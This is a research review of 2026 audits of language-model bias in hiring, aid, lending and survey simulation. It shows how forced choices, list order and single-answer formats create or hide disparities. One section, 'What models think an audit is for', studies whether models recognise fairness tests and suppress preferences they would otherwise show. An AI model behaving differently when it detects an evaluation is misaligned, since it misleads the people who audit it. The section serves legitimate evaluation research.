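Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but individual scores still differed a lot. For one weakened résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Such gaps ran in both directions, so an audit that used only a few names could have found a bias either way.

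### Letting the model call it a tie

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested what happens when a model may call two résumés equal. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a final section about interests and community activities. In most versions this section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, some more openly than others. Nine open-weight models compared these versions with the same résumé without the section, in both orders. The prompt either forbade, allowed or encouraged ties.

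When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal. When it forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the résumé listed first. Forced choices between an Anglo candidate and another candidate produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. If both rates come from the same pairs, that ratio means a split of about 28 to 72. The disparity disappeared when the prompt allowed ties.

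Missed hints alone don't explain this result, because in a separate task the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, and every time when the hints were most explicit.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. They point out that in forced choices, a final section with no ethnic hints won 64.8% of the time, while the sections for the five backgrounds, including Anglo, won 58.8 to 63.4% of the time. The models seem to have favored résumés just for having the extra section. But position alone can't produce a gap between groups that appear first equally often. If the order was balanced in the Anglo comparisons too, the ratio must reflect something in the text, either the ethnic background or the activities mentioned.

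Whatever the cause, any shared gap between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points when the models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. A gap that small can still decide a forced choice between near-identical résumés, as in the fourth row of the table above. Yes/no answers did not help measure the gap, because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

### When a tie is informative

A tie is good evidence of equal treatment only if the model would choose the better candidate when there is one. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether models choose the better candidate and whether they treat equally qualified candidates equally. In some résumé pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications. In others, the candidates were equally qualified but differed in signs of race and gender. The models could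 decline to choose. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Declined when candidates were equal | Chose the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 74% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose about equally often when the candidates were equal. But Llama also declined in many pairs where one candidate was better. Across the main set of jobs, it chose the better candidate in at most half of the pairs that differed by a single qualification. Llama's ties are therefore weaker evidence than Claude's that the model detected no difference between the candidates.

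Some gaps remained when models could decline. When asked to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for a software engineering job, Gemma 3 12B chose the woman 42% of the time and the man 27%. GPT-5 declined every time. Women also had the advantage in forced choices, so some models favor women whether or not they can decline.

The results for race were less stable. For software engineering, the models favoured Black candidates when forced to choose but White candidates when allowed to decline. Castleman and colleagues report that the models favoured Black candidates overall in both formats, so the reversal may be specific to that job.

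### Order and labels

In Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), 22 models had to choose between two different CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so differences in quality cancelled out. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 favoured women. Men were selected at 0.76 times the rate of women, just below the 0.8 guideline.

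When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored slightly higher, but the difference was negligible. The results are compatible with two explanations. Comparing two people may have led the models to use gender to break near-ties. Or the models may have had the same slight lean in both formats, which could have decided many of the choices between CVs because language models had written all the CVs for a given profession and many were probably close in quality.

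Labels alone can create an apparent gender gap. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women, several models slightly favoured A. When he alternated the labels between the genders, the models chose men and women equally often.

Most of the models in that study also favoured the candidate listed first. The four models tested by Roy and colleagues instead favoured the second. They chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were weaker, though the quality level at which the preference switched varied by model. In résumé comparisons, position mostly had a larger effect than gender.

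Yin and colleagues also distinguish cases where position breaks a tie from cases where it overrides a preference. If the model chooses the same résumé in both orders at a temperature of 0, they call the preference robust. If the choice changes with the order, they sample repeatedly at a temperature of 1, using each order equally often. An even split indicates indifference. If one résumé wins more often, the model has a "fragile" preference that the order had overridden. They found such cases, so the order can lead a model to recommend the candidate it prefers less.

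This test works only if a model's answers vary at a temperature of 1, and those of post-trained models often don't. It can also take many samples, because position bias can leave only a small lead to detect. In an earlier example, position bias reduced a 62% preference to 52%.

### FairFund-Bench

If formats have such different effects, they could explain why audits disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this idea on 14 models, using 600 appeals for help with rent, medical or education costs. The claimants' names signalled race and gender. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each group. The table compares each racial group with White claimants, and negative numbers mean worse treatment.

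| Claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The same models thus favoured minorities in one format and penalized some of them in another, but the reversal is small and clear only for Asian claimants. A gap of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about one of every 15 rankings.

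Some groups, which Lukk calls transparent, contained the same appeal under different names, making the comparison obvious. Disguised groups mixed different appeals, and names were balanced across appeals over many groups. When dividing money in transparent groups that varied race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised groups, it did so 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

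Lukk concludes that obvious audits understate bias. But some of the increase may be noise, because these averages ignore the direction of each model's gap. Random gaps therefore count as disparities, and equal splits produce no random gaps.

The ranking prompt had no option for a tie. Models gave tied ranks anyway in 6.8% of the transparent groups that varied race, and Lukk excluded those answers as invalid. In the other 93%, the models put identical appeals in a strict order, although most of them divided money equally among the same appeals. Adding the ties back changed the estimated racial gaps in ranking by at most 0.002 positions, so excluding them did little harm. This doesn't show how often the models would have tied if the prompt had allowed it.

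### Hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each area had 12 basic applications, which appeared under the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes/no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

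None of the 36 planned comparisons (four demographic contrasts, three formats and three areas) showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For Black applicants compared with White applicants in hiring, the results were:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes/no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
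| Ranking, with extra data | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The advantage in ratings was about half the size of the one in FairFund-Bench. It was positive in four of the five models, so a small real effect is plausible. The rankings showed no sign of a penalty.

To test how small a disparity their rankings could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage data. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian claimants. The study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could have gone unnoticed in both.

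List position had an effect on rankings at least comparable to that of demographics. Being listed first improved ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The interval for the difference includes zero, so list position may not matter more than demographics.

Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts allowed ties. They did not test forced ordering because, they argue, a strict order over identical applications would measure little except position, and they acknowledge that forcing an order could explain part of Lukk's reversal. But forcing probably isn't the main cause. In the disguised groups, their models never ranked applications as tied even though they could, so banning ties should make little difference there. Yet when Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants, it was larger in disguised groups (0.075 positions)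 than in transparent ones (0.050).

The materials may matter more. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

Their own study also nearly reported a false reversal. When they reworded the rating prompt in one check, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The schedule for that check had happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. With the applications balanced, the effect of the new wording was within 0.01 points of zero.

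### What models think an audit is for

Equal treatment in an obvious audit could mean that the model detected the test and suppressed a preference it would otherwise show. Lukk considers this possible because the equal splits were specific to race and gender. When transparent groups varied the cause of a person's hardship instead, the median model split the money equally only 3% of the time. But unlike a name, the cause of hardship may be a reason to give someone more money.

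Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, with applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They also showed models the earlier requests in new conversations and asked what each request was for. One version of the question listed five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias" and "cannot determine", while the other was open-ended.

| Group of four applications | Tied | Called a fairness test, from the list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
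|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names differ by race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, names differ by race (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, no demographic contrast (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied otherwise identical applications whether or not race varied, so the ties were not specific to race. The models also took both kinds of group to be fairness tests, so the study can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing four copies of the same application.

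The results for disguised groups depended heavily on whether models chose from a list of answers or used their own words. Choosing from the list, models called 70% of these groups fairness tests. They also called 74% of the placebos fairness tests, although the placebos had no demographic contrast to detect, so the 70% is weak evidence that the disguise had failed. In their own words, models called only 2% of the disguised groups fairness tests. Listing "fairness test" as an answer apparently led models to choose it, even though they could have said that they couldn't tell. The 2% could be too low, because an unvalidated keyword search classified the open answers.

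### Opposite results in the same format

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, always asked for a yes/no decision on whether to call an applicant. They tested 14 models at a temperature of 0, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black-sounding or White-sounding. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers | Gap in percentage points |
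|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names and men. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no significant racial gap, and most favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. A single model from 2023 is thin evidence for a general change between generations, but the models clearly differ from one another.

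The sizes of these gaps are harder to compare. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, and the answers in the other pairs don't show how far apart the scores were. It also answered "yes" for nearly everyone, so few applications were close to its cutoff. If scores are normally distributed, its gap of 2.12 points corresponds to a difference in scores of about 0.13 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, Llama's larger gap of 3.01 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.08, because its cutoff was near the middle of the distribution.

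Every model received the same prompt, so the format can't explain the change in direction. Earlier audits that Lukk reviewed also disagree within a single format. Gaebler and colleagues had models rate candidates one at a time and found that the models favoured women and minorities, while Salinas and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of task and some of the same models. Format explains some of the disagreement between audits, most clearly where a forced choice between near-identical résumés produces a disparity that disappears when ties are allowed. Results also depend on the model, the applications and the names.

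## Single answers and stated distributions in simulated surveys

In a simulated survey, a language model answers in place of human respondents. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, called a persona, such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree, and asks how that person would answer a survey question. Companies use simulated respondents to test products and messages, and political scientists use them to try out questionnaires, because simulation costs far less than interviewing people.

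A researcher can ask for one answer per persona and count the answers, or ask for the probability of every option and average the probabilities. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach emulation and the second estimation.

Counting single answers can lose the variety within groups even if the model knows exactly how each group would answer. Suppose a survey asks adults in a town whether they agree with closing the centre to cars, and the model knows the distribution of answers in each age group. Half the adults are under 40, and of these, 50% agree, 30% are unsure and 20% disagree. Of the older adults, 25% agree, 30% are unsure and 45% disagree.

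| Method | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults | 37.5% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Most likely answer for each persona, counted | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Distribution for each persona, averaged | 37.5% | 30% | 32.5% |

In the count, nobody is unsure, all the younger personas agree and all the older ones disagree. If the three answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, age explains 9% of the variation among the real adults and 100% among the simulated ones. This loss of spread is called variance collapse. Adding more personas would not fix it, because each new one would repeat its group's answer.

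Sampling each persona's answer with the right probabilities would restore the variety, but post-trained models often give their most likely answer nearly every time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports 28 study outcomes for which a model gave every simulated participant the same answer.

### Four models and two surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared the two methods using the General Social Survey, which covers social attitudes in the United States, and World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents, about 100 for each question. In one prompt they asked the model to predict the person's answer, and in the other they asked for the probability that the person would choose each option.

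They compared the simulated and human answer shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q with average M, it is

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the options. It is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no option in common. In the town example, the count has a divergence of 0.17 from the real adults and the averaged distributions have a divergence of 0.

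| Model | US survey, single answers | US survey, distributions | World survey, single answers | World survey, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Stated distributions were closer to the human answers for every model on both surveys. The figures leave out invalid replies, which were common for the smaller models. On the world survey, 85% of Llama 8B's distributions and 40% of Haiku's were unusable.

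Chen and colleagues sampled the single answers at a temperature of 1, so the software did not apply argmax. But they prompted the model to predict one person's answer, and the best prediction is the answer that person is most likely to give. A model that does this perfectly will therefore produce an inaccurate total, just as argmax produced the most accurate labels but a distorted count in the voter file.

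Discretization does not explain the whole gap. On the world survey, the top option in Sonnet's stated distribution matched the real person's answer 27.7% of the time, compared with 23.6% for its single answers. The other models with valid replies also improved, by varying amounts. If a single answer were just the top option of the same distribution, the two figures would be equal, so asking for a distribution seems to have improved the model's estimate as well. The stated distributions still predicted individuals poorly. A table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics was right about 39% of the time.

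*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, run as a pilot with 30, 50 or 100 personas per demographic group. Each persona either chose one option or stated a distribution over the options. Stated distributions consistently matched the human answers better, and using more than 30 personas barely improved the results. When personas chose one option, most of them often chose the same one, and many options received no answers.

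The pilot's design probably exaggerated the difference. The simulations ran at a temperature of 0, which amounts to argmax. The model also wrote each persona from one attribute, such as being female, so personas with the same attribute were likely to give similar answers.

Correcting results with human data can nearly remove the gap in accuracy between stated distributions and sampled answers. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, scored how closely 15 models matched human answers on three surveys, with 100% for a perfect match. For the most powerful model in each of five families, prompted without personas, stated distributions averaged 80.1% and shares of five sampled answers averaged 64.0%. After a regression trained on human answers adjusted both, they averaged 85.1% and 84.6%.

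However, the regression may not have recovered much information from the sampled answers. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 adjusted scores for these five models were exactly 80.3%, across all the methods tested. This would be likely if the regression had often returned the same shares regardless of the model's replies.

### The same probabilities read in three ways

Comparing two prompts cannot fully separate the effect of counting from the effect of the prompt. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) avoided this problem by turning one set of probabilities into answers in several ways. The study used 14 decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and answered 68 questions about work for each one. For comparison, the researchers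 used data from 163 other employees to fit a regression that predicted answers to the same questions from the same profile fields.

| How probabilities became answers | Divergence from human answers, decision models | Divergence, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 0.22–0.41 | 0.36 |
| Most likely point | 0.19–0.46 | 0.26 |
| Random draw | 0.04–0.17 | 0.01 |

The probabilities are the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from the conversion. The regression, which was fitted to data from real people, lost variety in the same way as the language models. Variance collapse therefore comes partly from using single predictions, whether a regression or a language model makes them.

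Random draws restored the shares for each question but distorted the relationships between questions. Real employees who are enthusiastic about their work in one answer tend to be enthusiastic in related answers. Independent draws preserve this pattern only to the extent that the profiles make some people more enthusiastic than others. Drawing lowered the match with human correlations for every decision model, and by more than half for seven of them. This is a problem for researchers who want to know which opinions go together, but not for those who only want the total for one question.

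The variance lost by a single prediction follows from a standard formula. If Y is a person's answer and X is everything the predictor knows about the person, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The variance of survey answers is the sum of the variance between groups of people with different characteristics X and the average variance among people with the same X. Predicting each person's expected answer given X keeps only the variance between groups. If X explains a quarter of the total variance, the standard deviation of these ideal predictions is half that of the real answers.

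In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a Taiwanese election survey. They gave three language models a respondent's demographics, the respondent's answers to 28 questions, and the population's overall distribution of answers, then asked for the respondent's answers to 14 other questions, a task they call cross-survey transfer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the same information about each respondent and also trained on other respondents' answers.

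| Predictor | Correct answers | Standard deviation relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

Ku and colleagues suggest that language models may be preferable when a realistic spread of opinion matters more than accuracy. But errors can also spread predictions out, so a spread close to the real one is not enough to show that a model has captured real disagreement. On a scale from independence to unification with China, two of the three language models gave answers that varied more than the real ones (1.24 and 1.12 times as much). The three models averaged 23% correct on this question, compared with 56% for the random forest.

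### Demographics that predict too much

In Chen and colleagues' study, asking models for distributions brought the totals close to the human ones, but the models still made demographics too predictive of opinion. The researchers measured the share of variation in simulated answers that a characteristic explains, as in the town example, and subtracted the corresponding share for real people. A positive result means that the characteristic explains more of the variation in the simulation. The table gives the median excess and omits Llama 8B because it gave invalid replies.

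| Model | US survey, single answers | US survey, distributions | World survey, single answers | World survey, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.048 | +0.059 | +0.087 | +0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.081 | +0.104 | +0.107 | +0.103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.136 | +0.054 |

On some questions, the distortion was far larger than the median. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to about 67% in the simulations. On one world survey question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, education groups differ by less than five percentage points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. Counting only the most likely answers can easily turn a slight preference into a gap of that size.

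The distribution columns can show the same effect, depending on whether the researcher keeps the full distributions. In the town example, age explains 9% of the variation if they are kept. If the researcher replaces each distribution with its top option, or even its average score, age explains 100%, because everyone in an age group then has the same value.

Chen and colleagues describe choosing the top option only when they measure accuracy, and they write that their measure of demographic influence captures the full spread within groups. They do not say how they converted stated distributions for that measure, but they may have used argmax, because some results are missing. For single answers on the world survey, they report 32 combinations of question and characteristic for each model. For distributions, they report only 28 for Sonnet and 30 for Llama 70B, although neither model gave any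 invalid replies. A combination would drop out if every simulated respondent had the same answer, because there would be no variation to explain. That can easily happen with top options but almost never with full distributions. The combinations may be missing for another reason, but the distribution columns are weak evidence that the excess persists when the answer format changes.

Studies that kept the probabilities provide better evidence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated how much of the variation in each decision model's full distributions depended on the respondent, so no argmax step contributed to the result. The share ranged from 2.4% to 30.4%, compared with 1.2% for the regression on real employees. The regression may understate the true figure because it had few respondents to learn from and a penalty that pulled its estimates closer together.

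In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from three US surveys. For two open models, they drew each answer at random from the token probabilities. Party identification explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much variation in these answers as it did among real people. For GPT-6.1 Sol, which provided only single answers, the ratio was 7.6 on the one survey they tested. Part of that larger excess could come from the single-answer format or from the model. The smaller excess in the open models must already have been present in their probabilities.

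Bang and colleagues also show that adding randomness is not a satisfactory fix. Raising the temperature or telling a model to avoid party stereotypes weakened the excessive correlations between opinions, but it also made each simulated person inconsistent. Real respondents mostly gave the same answer when asked again ten days later. With the usual fixes, the people simulated by one of the open models were only 33 to 59% as consistent as real respondents.

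The researchers instead put more of the variety into the personas. Each persona gets a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and, for the less interested, specific disagreements with its party. The researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities as if lowering the temperature to 0.15, and adjust the totals to match published survey results for each party. When they compared methods at equal consistency, these personas reproduced human correlations best in all six combinations of model and survey. Ordinary personas needed stronger sharpening, equivalent to a temperature of 0.05, to come close to human consistency, which reduced each party to its most common answers.

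This is like adding car ownership to each persona in the town example. If car ownership determined how people of the same age answered, one answer per persona would give the right total. Single answers lose variety when personas leave out the details that make people in the same group answer differently, and a short demographic profile leaves out most of those details.

### Base models and reasoning

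The best method also depends on the model's training. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics from a US opinion panel. For emulation, the models answered in their own words as interview participants, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. For estimation, the models stated the distribution of answers in a group. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers. A uniform guess of 25% for each option scores 0.271.

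| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-trained models did much worse than a uniform guess when they answered as individual participants, even at a temperature of 1.5. Base models did about as well as the uniform guess on this measure, and usually did better than it on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.142.

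In emulation, post-trained models also made differences between political, religious and income groups about twice as large as in reality, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The kind of model used may partly explain why some studies report stereotyping and others report flattening.

Prompting a model to reason before answering tends to narrow its answers further. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans chose among instant noodle brands under 12 promotions. Averaged over models and types of question, the divergence from human answers was 0.264 when the models were not asked to reason, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer. The differences are small, and the experiment involved only people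 in their twenties and one type of product, so the result needs to be repeated with other groups and products.

The same study gives an example of how little the most common choice reveals about a distribution. An artificial predictor that always named the brand chosen most often under each promotion had a divergence of 0.216 from the human brand choices. A second predictor, which ignored the promotions and gave each brand's overall share, had a divergence of 0.074. The best language model came closest, at 0.014.

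### Answer order in early survey studies

Before researchers commonly asked models to state distributions, many estimated the distributions from token probabilities. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from a US census survey. They used no personas and read the normalized probabilities of the option letters.

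All the models substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled "A", and small models often chose it almost regardless of the question. On the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population depending on the order of the two options. When the researchers averaged over different option orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on nearly every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

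This explains some earlier findings about whose opinions models represent. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options on every question. A group that splits 55 to 45 will seem better represented than one that splits 90 to 10, even though the model has expressed no opinion that resembles either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found across several surveys that the groups models seemed to represent best were those whose answers were closest to uniform.

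The order of the options still affects newer models' answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options in the US survey, 9.8% of Sonnet's single answers and 10.8% of Haiku's changed, compared with 1.1% and 2.6% when they repeated the same prompt. The changes were more frequent on the world survey.

### Whose opinion the numbers describe

The distribution of answers in a population is different from a model's own uncertainty. If 20% of adults believe a false claim, and the average adult guesses that 35% of other adults believe it, a well-informed model should give three different numbers. It should answer close to 0% when asked for the probability that the claim is true, 20% when asked what share of adults believe it, and 35% when asked what share the average adult would guess.

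| Request | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| How likely is the claim to be true? | Close to 0% |
| What share of adults believe it? | 20% |
| What share do adults think believe it? | 35% |

Only the first reply is the model's credence in the claim. The second is an estimate about people, and the model could be completely certain of it. The third is an estimate of people's beliefs about each other, which can matter when people act on what they assume others think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) explains this difference in its prompt and requests only the third kind of number.

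Many survey studies leave unclear whether the model should give its own answer or predict people's answers. A prompt without a persona may contain just a question and its options, and the researcher then compares the model's token probabilities with the answers of human groups. On a census question about health insurance, a language model has no answer of its own, so its probabilities can at best reflect what it has learned about people. On a question about the death penalty, they could reflect the model's own leaning, its estimate of public opinion or a mixture of the two, and the researcher cannot tell which from how closely they match public opinion.

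The correct answer format depends on what the survey is meant to measure. If 60% of a country's adults support a tax, a good simulation of them should split 60 to 40, and variance collapse is an error. But when the survey measures the model's own view and that view is firm, the model should consistently give the same answer.

Both of Chen and colleagues' prompts asked how a described person would answer, so the excess influence of politics in their results is a mistake about Americans. It does not show whether the models themselves trust banks. Similarly, counting the persona answers in favour of a policy would not measure how strongly the model favours it.

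## How to tell whether a finding depends on the answer format

To judge whether a published total is distorted, a reader needs to know what it is meant to measure. "The model favours group A in 80% of cases" could be a claim about the probabilities the model assigns, what a product built on the model will do, or how people would answer, and each claim requires measuring a different quantity.

| What the claim is about | What to measure | What would count against it |
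|---|---|---|
| The model's credence or strength of preference | Mean probability, averaged over both orders of the options | Probabilities close to one half |
| Behaviour in use | Answer share, with the product's own prompt, settings and typical cases | An even share under those conditions |
| A human population | Average of the distributions the model predicts for people | Disagreement with surveys of people |

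Studies can seem to conflict when a measure doesn't match the claim it is used to support. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. In another experiment, a model gave equally good résumés the same scores whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Morehouse and colleagues apply a principle from psychology that a measure predicts best when it is as general or specific as what it is meant to predict, so résumé scores are the better guide to hiring. The answer format may also explain part of the difference, because an association too weak to change a score can still determine every pairing.

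### When answer share is the right measure

Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two equally good clinics, and its probabilities are 52% and 48%. At a temperature of zero, all 10,000 people who ask hear about the same clinic, and the other gets no referrals. The mean probability describes the model accurately but is almost no guide to how many referrals each clinic gets. Twitter's cropping software similarly amplified small differences in its scores for the people in users' photographs. When a system returns one answer per case, people receive the amplified result, so an audit of the system should count answers.

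However, the count must reflect how the model will be used. If the chatbot samples at a temperature of 1, about 4,800 of the 10,000 people hear about the other clinic. The cases matter as much as the settings. In the earlier hiring example, the lean that decided every choice between identical applications hardly mattered when the applications differed. An answer share from identical pairs therefore overstates how much the lean will affect a hiring tool's choices, unless most real applicants are nearly identical.

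### An invented claim, measured again

In this invented example, a researcher describes 1,000 pairs of people. The two people in each pair have the same age, job and home town, but one belongs to group A and the other to group B. The researcher always lists the person from group A first, and a model has to name the more honest of the two. The model names the person from group A in 80% of the pairs, and the researcher reports that "the model thinks group A is more honest than group B in 80% of pairs".

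This is a claim about what the model thinks, so the probabilities matter. A second researcher repeats the question with group B listed first, and then in both orders with "no difference" as a permitted answer. In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model, in both orders, for the probability that the person from group A is more honest. From these probabilities, the researcher can count how many pairs pass cutoffs stricter than 50%. The table shows two possible sets of results.

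| Measurement | Claim is an artifact | Claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A, A listed first | 80% | 80% |
| Chose A, B listed first | 44% | 76% |
| Chose A, average of both orders | 62% | 78% |
| With a tie option: A / tie / B | 0% / 100% / 0% | 71% / 12% / 17% |
| Mean stated probability for A | 51% | 72% |
| Pairs with a probability for A above 55% | 5% | 75% |
| Pairs with a probability for A above 75% | 0% | 59% |
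| Pairs with a probability for A above 90% | 0% | 37% |

The original result is 30 points above an even split. When the claim is an artifact, position bias accounts for 18 of those points, because balancing the order lowers the share from 80% to 62%. Discretization accounts for another 11, the difference between 62% and the mean probability of 51%. The remaining point is a preference for group A. With 1,000 pairs, the 62% would pass a significance test, but the model's preference is so slight that its answer is a tie for every pair when ties are allowed.

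In the case where the claim holds up, position bias accounts for two of the 30 points above 50% and discretization for six, which leaves 22. The model still prefers group A when it can answer with a tie, and it gives group A a probability above 90% in more than a third of the pairs. Even then, a more accurate report than "in 80% of pairs" would say that the model gave group A an average probability of 72% and chose it in 78% of pairs when it had to choose.

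The researcher could check that the ties are informative, as in the résumé audits, by adding 200 pairs in which one person has a conviction for fraud, with that person coming equally often from each group. The model should name the other person in most of these pairs instead of answering "no difference".

Formats can also disagree in ways that fit neither column. The model might choose A in 80% of pairs in both orders but state 50% every time. As with the neutral answers about nationality, the model could have a lean so slight that it rounds to 50%, or it could have learned to sound neutral. Token probabilities or a task that never puts the two groups side by side can help separate these explanations. Results that match the artifact column refute only the claim about what the model thinks. A product that always listed group A first and forced a choice would still pick the person from group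 A as more honest in 80% of pairs.

### What judge models lose when they give a single score

The discarded probabilities are worth collecting only if they contain real information. The best test uses models that developers employ as judges to rate other models' replies, because the judges' scores can be compared with human ratings of the same replies. A judge that scores a reply from 1 to 9 gives some probability to each score. Researchers can take the most probable score (the mode), which is argmax applied to a scale, or the mean, which weights each score by its probability. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 5 with 60% probability and a 4 with 40%, and another reply a 5 with 60% and a 1 with 40%. Both replies have a mode of 5, but their means are 4.6 and 3.4.

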